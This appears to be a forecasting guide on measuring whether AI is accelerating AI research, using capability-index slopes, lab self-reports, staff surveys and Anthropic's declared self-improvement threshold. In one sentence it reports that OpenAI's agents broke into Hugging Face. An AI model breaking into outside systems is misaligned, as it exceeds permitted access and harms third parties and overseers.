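The choice of starting point can change the estimated pace by more than the effect a forecaster is looking for. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose by 24 points in 15 months, or 19 points a year, which is 1.4x the trend of 14 points a year. Starting from Claude Fable 5 in June gives 27 points a year, or 2.0x the trend. Starting from GPT-5 but using the years before April 2024 as the baseline gives 2.3x. All three calculations end with Fable 5.2, and a forecaster who has not chosen a baseline beforehand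 can pick the most convenient result.

A single large jump can make the estimated change in slope depend heavily on where the break is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is an essay about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the slope after a break at Opus 4.5 was 1.86 times the earlier slope, but with the break at Opus 4.6 it was 4.28 times. The essay's title comes from the second figure, since two months at 4.28 times the earlier rate equal about 8.6 months of earlier progress.

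A slope between two neighbouring models mostly reflects those two models rather than the overall trend. The essay's scores, read off a chart, were roughly 153 and 161. If each had a standard error of 1.5 points, the true pace could have been anywhere from about 1.5x to 4.7x. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. The essay described the jump as probably an outlier that a larger training run might explain. Such a jump is a reason to wait for the next two or three models before changing a forecast by much.

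Release decisions can also distort the slope. If a company keeps its best model private for months, the public record stalls, then jumps when the company releases that model or a successor. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on thezvi's blog, argues that in the data from Anthropic that METR reviewed, public models alone could support the explanation that there was one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7x to 1.9x and made that explanation hard to maintain.

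Companies can also create an apparent speedup by releasing models more often. Suppose a company's capability rises steadily by 15 points a year. If it releases a model every six months, its best public score is on average three months old, or 3.75 points behind. With monthly releases, the score is about 0.6 points behind. Switching from six-month to monthly releases within a year therefore adds about 3 points to that year's apparent growth, so the company seems to improve 1.2 times as fast. Epoch AI guarded against this by drawing a line between successive record scores instead of holding each score flat until the next one, and its main conclusions did not change.

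Finally, scores can change without a new model, because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as results come in. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by November. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 in the same analysis to 166 by 23 October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Bogaart and colleagues report that the change of method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but the newest models' scores evidently moved more over the autumn.

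This matters for Fable 5.2 because the September trend uses the older scores. Its score of 174 is at the upper edge of the 90% range and almost exactly where it would be if the pace had doubled in June. If we use the upper half of the range to estimate the error, that score is about four times as likely if the pace doubled in June as if it stayed the same. If two of the 174 points come from re-estimation, the ratio falls to about 1.6. A proper comparison needs scores for the old records and the new one from the same edition of the index.

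Forecasters of research speed should also look at the index by field. Lee gave Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, three points below Fable 5.1. Astra led overall because of its mathematics score, but software engineering matters more directly for running experiments.

### Separating AI's contribution from other inputs

A steeper slope is evidence of a research speedup, whatever its cause. To estimate the part attributable to AI, a forecaster has to subtract the contributions of training compute, experiment compute, staff and data, but only to the extent that these inputs grew faster than in the baseline period. Companies also bought more hardware and hired more people during the baseline, yet the index rose in a straight line, perhaps because new ideas were getting harder to find. Subtracting all growth in inputs would therefore understate AI's contribution.

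The worked example below uses Greenblatt's constants (two-thirds of progress from algorithms, and exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute) with invented inputs. Suppose a company's models improve at 2x.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 1.5 times as fast as in the baseline | 1.5 × 1/3 | 0.5 of the 2.0 |
| Pace of algorithmic research that remains | (2 − 0.5) / (2/3) | 2.25x |
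| Experiment compute is twice its baseline trend | 2^0.45 | 1.37x |
| Staff is 30% above its baseline trend | 1.3^0.55 | 1.16x |
| Part left for AI | 2.25 / (1.37 × 1.16) | 1.4x |

Without AI's contribution, the company would still have moved at about 1.55x, so AI multiplied its overall pace by only 1.3. If inputs had stayed on their baseline trends, AI would have accounted for the whole doubling. The same slope can therefore support very different claims about AI. This calculation also treats all the extra compute as an independent cause, the point on which METR and Tadepalli disagreed.

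*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos Preview jump. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It said this was its most direct evidence but also the part it could least substantiate in public. If the explanation is right, the largest jump of early 2026 was almost no evidence that AI had sped up research.

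Staff numbers need similar care. In OpenAI's records, weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through both hiring and transfers. The growth picked up after July, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Counting all of these people as additional capability researchers would subtract too much for staff and understate AI's contribution. Data is even harder to subtract, because a count of words or training tasks does not measure their quality.

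### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency seems easier to use as a measure, since it leaves out the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's data allow rough estimates. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 125.8 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Fifteen months later, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.3 with about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh as much. On this comparison, efficiency improved 4.8-fold per year, which means the compute required halved about every five months.

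Uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute alone widens that estimate to between 2.2-fold and 8.8-fold per year. Other pairs of models give much higher figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took an estimated 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released six months later, scored about three points higher with an eighth of the compute, which would be a 55-fold improvement per year. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the two companies, and annualising a six-month difference magnifies every error in it.

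If efficiency used to improve 4.8-fold per year, doubling the pace would raise that to 4.8², or 23-fold. The two pairs differ by more than that increase, so public comparisons of this kind can't reliably detect a doubling. They also compare a leading model with a cheaper follower, which might have benefited from methods or data that someone else paid to develop.

Companies could publish cleaner data on the pace of model progress. thezvi's *AI #196*, a weekly review from late November 2026, reports that OpenAI released figures on how its pretraining perplexity had improved and proposed this as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Measured on a fixed set of text, it would be unaffected by changes in the mix of benchmarks and could show whether each unit of compute was producing more improvement than before. But pretraining comes before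 reinforcement learning, which seems to account for much of the acceleration since 2024, so a steady perplexity trend would not show whether later stages of training had sped up.

### One step up, or a pace that keeps rising

Reasoning models appear to have raised the pace once, after which the ECI followed a new straight line. A feedback loop could raise it repeatedly, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose every 15-point gain on the ECI makes research 20% faster. If the first gain takes 12 months, the next three take 10, 8.3 and 6.9 months. But if each gain is also 20% harder to achieve than the last, the effects cancel and every gain takes 12 months. Feedback therefore accelerates progress only if AI's help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

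A single step up in pace and a steadily rising pace can produce the same gain in one year but very different gains in the next. For example, a record might rise by 30 points in a year, against a baseline of 15. If the pace stepped up once, it was 30 points a year throughout. If the pace was rising, it might have climbed evenly from 15 to 45. If the pattern continues, the next year would bring 30 points in the first case and 60 in the second, or 2x and 4x the baseline.

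The best evidence is the score halfway through the year, which should be 15 points above the start with a step and 11 points above it with a rising pace. If each score has an error of 1.5 points, this 4-point gap is about two standard errors, so a year of good data is barely enough to tell the patterns apart. Forecasters will often have to judge from the inputs instead. A step fits a new training method that everyone adopts once, while a rising pace is more plausible if each new model brings a larger uplift than the one before.

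Curve fitting has not settled what shape the acceleration takes. Epoch AI compared how well eight shapes, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, predicted later scores from earlier ones. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the three accelerating measures, but several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each. An earlier paper on Epoch AI's index warned that its test for acceleration assumed a single break, while a real acceleration could be gradual. A forecaster who looks only for a break may therefore misdate a gradual acceleration or mistake it for a one-time jump that has already ended.

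### Pauses and limits on chips and power

Forecasts of pace can fail for reasons unrelated to AI's usefulness. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training in 2026. Suppose a forecast requires a company to average 2x over a year, but all progress stops for part of that year. The table shows the pace the company would need in the remaining months to reach that average, and the uplift that would produce that pace with Greenblatt's constants.

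| Length of pause | Pace required afterwards | Uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0x | 5.3x |
| Two weeks | 2.08x | 5.8x |
| Three months | 2.67x | 9.8x |

A two-week pause barely changes the uplift required, but a three-month pause nearly doubles it. Neither pause changes how productive researchers are with AI, so a forecaster should lower a forecast about the company's pace but leave one about uplift unchanged. The table overstates the loss if people keep improving methods during the pause, because some of the lost progress would return as a jump when training resumes. A pause at one developer matters less for a forecast about the best model from any company, because a competitor can still set the record.

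The reason for a pause can also affect the forecast. If a company pauses because its models have become dangerously capable, a forecaster may raise their estimate of AI's potential contribution but still lower the probability of a fast pace by the deadline, especially if the company will resume only after building new safeguards.

Chip supply takes longer to have an effect. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a gap between chip generations. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that total capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold per year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold per year, growth in the total should eventually slow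 to the same rate.

Slower growth in compute would have a modest effect on a forecast. If a company's training compute slowed from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold growth per year, the uplift needed to double overall progress would rise from 5.3x to about 5.7x. If its training compute stopped growing, the uplift needed would be about 7.4x, and probably higher because experiment compute would stop growing too. A single company can escape the global limit for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Raw chip speed also understates some gains. Bogaart and colleagues note that performance at running finished models can improve much more. A company that uses many AI agents benefits directly from that improvement.

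Power could become the tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres worldwide had about as much power capacity in January 2026 as New York State uses at its peak. Assume that chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold per year, power capacity would then have to grow about 1.8-fold per year, more than tripling in two years. Delays in building that capacity should lower forecasts for 2028 more than forecasts for the next six months, because companies already have the hardware they will use in the near term.

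### Which changes in pace should move a forecast

The ratios below are judgements, and they apply to a forecast that research will move at twice the pace of a baseline period fixed in advance. All scores should come from the same edition of the index.

| Result | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| The slope is at least 1.7x the baseline over six months and four or more record models, and training compute, experiment compute and staff have stayed near their earlier trends | Raise: ratio of about 2.5, so 20% becomes 38% |
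| The same slope, with no information about inputs | Raise for a speedup from any cause: ratio of about 2.5. Raise slightly for an AI-attributable one: ratio of about 1.5, so 20% becomes 27% |
| One record lands above the 90% range | Raise slightly: ratio of about 1.2, so 20% becomes 23% |
| The slope stays at or below the baseline for nine months, with no long pause and no sign of stronger unreleased models | Lower: ratio of about 0.5, so 20% becomes 11% |
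| A leading company stops most training for three months or more before the deadline | Lower a forecast of its pace, using the pace still required; leave a forecast of uplift alone |
| A record on trend, a score that changes through re-estimation, more frequent releases, or one slow quarter for chips | Leave alone |

These ratios overlap with those for time horizons, because both measures depend heavily on programming tasks. A forecaster who has already raised a forecast because of a model's time horizon should raise it only slightly more when the same model sets a record on the index.

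## What laboratories report about themselves

AI companies have data that no public index contains, such as which code a model wrote, how long agents ran, and how often researchers had to correct them. Anthropic and OpenAI published many such figures in 2026. Each company decides what to count, how to count it, and when to publish, so its figures are harder to interpret than benchmark scores.

### Shares of code and of research

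Anthropic's most quoted figure is the share of its merged code (code accepted into the company's shared projects) that Claude writes. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that this share was over 80% in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025.

The share of code Claude writes can't exceed 100%, so it rises less and less as Claude takes over. When it goes from 80% to 90%, Claude's output relative to people's more than doubles, from four lines for each line a person writes to nine. The share is also the same whether a researcher specified every function or typed a single sentence.

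The 80% figure fits awkwardly with Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per contributor. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, each contributor wrote 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2021–2024. If Claude wrote 90%, each contributor wrote 0.8 times as much, which is easier to believe. The true share was probably well above 80%, or Anthropic's records credit people with some of Claude's code. News coverage of the essay also varied. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the lower number in its headline, while The Decoder wrote "over 90". A forecaster who read the two articles a month apart could mistake the difference for growth in Claude's share.

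The share of code that Google attributes to AI depends heavily on the denominator. In mid-2024, its engineers reported that AI supplied half of the characters in new code. They divided the characters accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and typed characters, leaving out pasted text. That October, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Google's programmers surely didn't halve their use of AI in a few months, so the company must have counted differently.

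Even a well-defined share of code written by AI is weak evidence about the pace of research. The Decoder and The Next Web report that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company described as a case of Amdahl's law.

Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. On its R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. If Claude did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.35x. The speedup could be larger, since Claude also assists with work that people lead.

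Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work. A newer model might rate Claude's part more generously, or might be better at recognising it in the records. The company could separate these effects from a real increase by having one model rate the February and August work together and having people check a sample without knowing the dates.

A forecaster who has written down an expectation will find the next edition of the index easier to interpret. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 43% in December. An S-shaped curve through the same points, with the odds growing at a steady rate, reaches 79%. A December figure of 45% would be a large increase, but it would be evidence against the S-curve.

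Anthropic also measures how well models choose what to do next in research, which is harder to automate than coding. According to gentic.news, the company compared the next step a person chose in a research session with the step a model proposed. The best model's proposal was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The result depends on which moments the company selects, because a moment just before the person wasted a day of work favours the model. Picking a good next step within a project is also easier than choosing which project to pursue.

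### What staff say about their productivity

Anthropic's staff have reported larger and larger gains.

| Date | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | About 1.5x |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff, on Mythos Preview | About 4x |
| Mid-2026 | Staff using Mythos 5 | About 6x |
| Autumn 2026 | Staff using the most capable internal model | About 12x |

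The gentic.news article gives the March figure, and The Indian Express gives the last two. METR took those two from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. The reported uplift rose eightfold in little more than a year, but the rows don't form a consistent series. The March figure is a median, and the autumn figure is an average. If nine people answer 5x and one answers 75x, the average is 12x and the median is 5x. People who already use the newest internal model may also be its most enthusiastic users.

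The slope of Anthropic's index provides a rough check on the staff's estimates of their own productivity. With Greenblatt's constants, a 1.9x acceleration in model improvement corresponds to an uplift of about 4.7x if AI causes all of it, while an uplift of 12x would make models improve about 3 times as fast. Either the staff overestimate their productivity, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or the work they did at that level hasn't yet appeared in finished models. If the slope is still near 2x in mid-2027, overestimation will look much more likely.

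Anthropic has also used staff surveys to argue that its models are not very capable. Its February 2026 risk report cited one to support the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which changes the result of a 15-person survey by nearly seven percentage points.

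METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Its objection that matters most to forecasters was that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A model could double the pace of staff's work even if they all correctly answer that it can't replace them.

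### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how often its agents succeed. It reported that their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. On 18 November, it reported that their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen from 13% to 35%.

These are estimates because nobody grades thousands of everyday work sessions by hand. In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI classifier reads each session, estimates how long a person would have needed, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves sessions with an uncertain outcome out of the success rate. If 100 sessions included 40 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 30 uncertain cases, the reported success rate would be 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The classifier may also accept work with hidden faults.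 According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Success varies widely with the kind of work.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
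| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

This spread makes the average sensitive to which tasks researchers delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. For example, a team that gives its agents only the code for running finished models might record 25% success. If it then gives them enough monitoring work to make up 39% of their tasks, its average rises to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. Changes in delegation can also hide progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by publishing the average for a fixed mix of tasks alongside the actual average.

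Figures from OpenAI's September and November reports can be safely compared only within the same report, such as March with October in the November edition. In September, OpenAI counted a task as successful even if a person had stepped in, which happened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar describes the November figures as covering tasks completed without human intervention. OpenAI also updated its method between the reports.

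### Why the same chart can look steep or flat

Ramez Naam read OpenAI's September chart as flat, and he made a similar argument about the November data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Slow growth in the 80% time horizon is compatible with a success rate that doubled in seven months.

A forecaster can fit the logistic curve that METR uses for time horizons to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long.

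| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope k | 1.00 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6x |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3x |

On these curves, the length of task that agents complete half the time doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend. The length they complete 80% of the time barely grew. Agents improved a great deal at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones, so the curve became shallower. The 80% values are extrapolated far below two hours and are only illustrative, though the October value is close to Naam's own estimate of about 16 minutes.

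The 50% measure matters more when a failed attempt does little harm, as when a researcher starts ten agents and keeps the best result. The 80% measure matters more when somebody has to check every result or one undetected error can ruin an expensive training run. Naam is right that researchers can't yet leave agents alone with most of their work, but his reading doesn't show that AI's help has stopped growing, because a 2x speedup doesn't require agents that work alone.

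Naam's nine-minute estimate for Google comes from data that the company released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. They also don't show that Google's agents are about half as capable as OpenAI's, because the companies' tasks, time estimates and graders differ. Gentic.news reports that Anthropic's success rate on its hardest open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because nobody has given both companies' agents the same tasks.

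### What OpenAI spends and what its staff would trade

OpenAI also publishes how much its researchers use agents. The median researcher's daily use was worth about $600 in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day in October. OpenAI calculates these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so they are not its actual costs, and they can change when a new model has a different price.

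Measuring agent use by running time avoids the problem of prices, but the units differ between reports. In August, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays (blocks of eight hours) for every workday of human labour. For October, Infobae gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. If people work five days out of seven, that equals about 8 per human workday, so agent use grew about 2.6-fold over those two months, rather than the 1.8-fold obtained without converting the units.

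Spending and running time are inputs, and rapid growth in them may mean only that agents have become easier to start. OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these measures. It also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that its available computing power had grown significantly too.

The September report's evidence about requests for help may be more revealing. Researchers posted fewer questions in a main internal help channel, and one team stopped its troubleshooting office hours because so few people came. Nobody creates such records to impress anyone, and staff can't easily exaggerate them. They show that agents removed one real delay, but not how much faster research became.

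OpenAI surveyed staff on what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, which is a better question than how productive they feel. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), 101 members of the research organisation answered, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute.

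These answers can be converted into a change of pace. A team that would accept having only 60% of its staff to keep its agents values them as much as a 1.67-fold increase in headcount. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, that gives a pace of 1.32x. Willingness to give up 30% of compute implies that the agents are worth a 1.43-fold increase in compute, which gives 1.17x with an exponent of 0.45. The results differ because the staff's answers imply a higher exponent for compute than Greenblatt's. If the exponents still add up to one, both answers fit a labour exponent of 0.41 and a pace of about 1.23x.

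That is far below what a reported 12x productivity gain would suggest, though the 12x comes from another company. The calculation may understate the effect of AI, because a team could give up its least productive 40% and lose much less than 40% of its output. The choice was also hypothetical and had no consequences for the respondents. But considering a trade makes people compare AI with resources whose value they know, so repeats of the question could be among the more useful staff surveys.

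OpenAI also polled researchers internally, and 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The question's wording closely resembles OpenAI's definition of "High" capability in AI self-improvement. The result is strong evidence that the models had passed that level, but because 96% already agreed, the poll can't register much further progress.

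Researchers also named the people or models behind the main ideas in recent systems. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety still credited people with all the ideas they named. The evidence for this change is a few recollections, but it matters because coming up with ideas is the part of the work that would limit a large speedup.

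### OpenAI's own measures of its models

If heavier use of agents had already transformed research at OpenAI, its models should be improving faster. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the public frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two scales match, OpenAI's models are improving 1.17 times as fast as the public frontier. Under the simple error model used for the public index, a difference of that size takes about 20 months to distinguish from noise, and OpenAI had 15 months of data. The figure is therefore compatible with no acceleration. It is also weak evidence about the latest agents, because most of the growth in their use came after May 2026.

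The perplexity figures that OpenAI published in late November show a sharper change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads them as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2, and that the next internal model is better still. Changes in how the models divide text into tokens may distort the comparison, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested the models on only a small amount of text. The improvement is still evidence of faster progress in one stage of training, but it doesn't show whether AI, larger training runs or human ideas caused it.

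### Anthropic's threshold and how its position changed

Anthropic has committed itself to a definition of the event that many forecasts concern. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its test for a doubling: "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at baseline. The policy sets several conditions:

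- Anthropic observes or expects the doubling.
- The pace is double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- A continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The version of Anthropic's definition that Chan and colleagues quoted earlier in 2026 used the progress of 2018–2024 as its baseline. On Epoch AI's index, the best models improved 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 as before. If the slower rate is typical of 2018–2024, the industry nearly doubled that pace before AI was doing much research. Meeting the definition with the newer baseline therefore requires faster progress. A forecaster who applied the old definition to a new announcement would misjudge how fast Anthropic was progressing.

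Anthropic restated its position several times in 2026, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview card | Not crossed |
| July | Opus 5 card | Not crossed |
| August | Risk report | Acceleration of less than 2x |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 card | Effect on research in line with current trends |
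| Late September | Opus 5.5 card | Speedup of at least 1.5x |
| Autumn | Haiku 5.5 card | Slope of about 1.7x |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | May "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 card | Model doesn't meet it, though the company is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Threshold met |

Anthropic's explanation for the faster trend also changed. In April, according to *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than ever but credited the faster trend to human research. By August it described its models as a key factor in sustaining that trend, though it remained fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speedup. METR thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

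The figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 come from thezvi, and they don't by themselves show that the pace was rising. "At least 1.5x" is a lower bound, so the true value could have been 1.7x, and the later 1.9x figure covers more models. To find out whether the slope rose during the autumn, a forecaster would have to recalculate all three figures with the same models and break date.

Judging models one at a time can also miss an acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Mythos 5.1's effect on research as "in line with current trends", but the trend itself may have been well above the old pace. Each model can be a modest step beyond the last while the company as a whole approaches double the old pace. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) made a similar complaint about how Anthropic applies its thresholds and rejected the company's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not met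 this threshold.

A day after publishing that conclusion, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

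The declaration would resolve a question about whether Anthropic would announce the crossing, but not one about whether the pace had actually doubled. It should raise a forecast of actual doubling only moderately, because Anthropic had written eight days earlier that the crossing might be imminent, and METR had published its 1.9x estimate in between. Someone who was already 70% sure that the declaration would follow could use it to raise a 20% forecast of doubling to at most 29%.

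### Incentives to report high and low numbers

The declaration of 10 November appeared in Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the regulator's staff can ask a company to substantiate its claims. The company may revise its text in response, or for other reasons. An invented figure is therefore less likely in a registration statement than in a blog post.

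The legal checks on what a company tells investors are weaker when the statement is a forecast of acceleration. To win a case over a statement of belief, investors generally have to show that the company didn't hold the belief or concealed facts that undermined it. Anthropic also placed its statements on acceleration among its risk factors, where companies tend to warn freely because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit, while overstating one rarely does. The legal setting is therefore good evidence that Anthropic believed what it wrote, but not that its forecast is right.

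Anthropic also needed the same document to attract buyers. In the amendment containing the declaration, it set a price range that valued the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the original filing as presenting recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as the core of the business plan. Investors who accept that plan would welcome news that it's working. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه* reports that sceptics regarded the 2 November wording as partly marketing.

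However, Anthropic did little to publicise the declaration. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. If Anthropic had wanted the declaration as advertising, it would probably have publicised it more, so legal caution seems the better explanation.

Laboratories also have reasons to report low numbers. Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold brings extra work, including records of all critical AI development activity, ambitious security research and systematic assessments of its models' alignment. A high number may also invite regulation. But the burden of declaring the threshold met is bearable, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop development, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following its more demanding industry-wide recommendations on its own.

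Competition also limits what companies publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the company's redactions to METR's assessment. He said the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. When companies withhold information for this reason, outsiders see the conclusion but not the strongest evidence for it, whether the reported speedup is high or low.

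Executives who want the whole industry to slow down have another reason to publish high numbers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI released its September figures over a holiday weekend, alongside its chief scientist's warning about the dangers of faster progress and his call for a slowdown. OpenAI published the November figures on the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The timing connected both sets of figures to events the company wanted people to notice, but it doesn't show that OpenAI altered the data. A fixed quarterly schedule would make it harder to choose a flattering month.

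### Admissions against interest

A company's statement is most informative when the company would have been unlikely to make it unless it were true. Suppose a company would announce rapid growth in its use of AI with 95% probability if research is about to double in pace, and with 80% probability if it isn't. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If the company would make a damaging admission with 30% probability if research is about to double in pace and 5% if it isn't, the admission has a ratio of 6. Silence is weak evidence against a doubling, with a ratio of about 0.74, because companies usually keep such things to themselves in both cases.

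OpenAI sells coding agents, so its report that they succeed at only a quarter of one important kind of coding task deserves more trust than its spending figures. It also published its perplexity figures, which gave competitors a clearer view of its pretraining. Anthropic promises to watch for acceleration, but its amendment of 2 November admitted that in the past it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. This embarrassing admission is good evidence that Anthropic's own measurements lag. A forecaster should therefore treat a reassuring system card as a description of research done some months earlier.

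Anthropic also wrote in that amendment that it didn't expect Claude to be able to design successive leading models safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it would keep people involved for the foreseeable future. This could slow its research. If people have to do 5% of the original work, Amdahl's law limits the uplift to 20x, and with Greenblatt's exponent the pace of algorithmic research can't exceed about 5x. The commitment barely affects a forecast of 2x, but it should lower a forecast of 8x at Anthropic if the forecaster believes the company will keep to it under competition.

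Whether a statement goes against a company's interest depends on its audience. High numbers in a sales document and low numbers in a safety document both deserve less weight. An admission that harms a company with customers may help it with regulators, so few statements justify a ratio as high as 6.

### How far company figures should move a forecast

A company's self-reported figures are most useful for tracking change over time, provided the definition stays fixed. Comparing a company's figures with its own earlier ones cancels out any constant exaggeration and many differences between companies. The ratios below are judgements for a forecast that the pace of research will double.

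| Result | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A company declares a doubling on the basis of finished models, under a definition it set beforehand and at some cost to itself | Raise: ratio of about 2.5, so 20% becomes 38% |
| It declares a doubling on the basis of models it expects to build | Raise slightly: ratio of about 1.5, so 20% becomes 27% |
| Success on a fixed mix of research tasks doubles in six months, or staff would trade much more compute for their agents than before | Raise slightly: ratio of about 1.3, so 20% becomes 25% |
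| A company that sells AI agents reports no improvement for six months on a measure with room to rise | Lower slightly: ratio of about 0.7, so 20% becomes 15% |
| More AI-written code, higher spending on agents, larger self-reported productivity gains, or a rise that follows a change of method | Leave alone |

McCandlish also promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". After the declaration of 10 November, a report that only repeats that the threshold has been met should not change a forecast. A larger change would be justified if Anthropic gave the slope for a fixed set of models, showed how much of that slope it credits to AI, and published its earlier internal forecasts beside the results.

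## Outside reviewers with access to internal data

In a high-access assessment, outsiders examine a company's non-public data and draw their own conclusions. The estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before comes from METR's assessment of the company, published on 5 November 2026. Readers can see METR's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them, so a forecaster has to decide how far to trust the reviewers.

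### What METR saw

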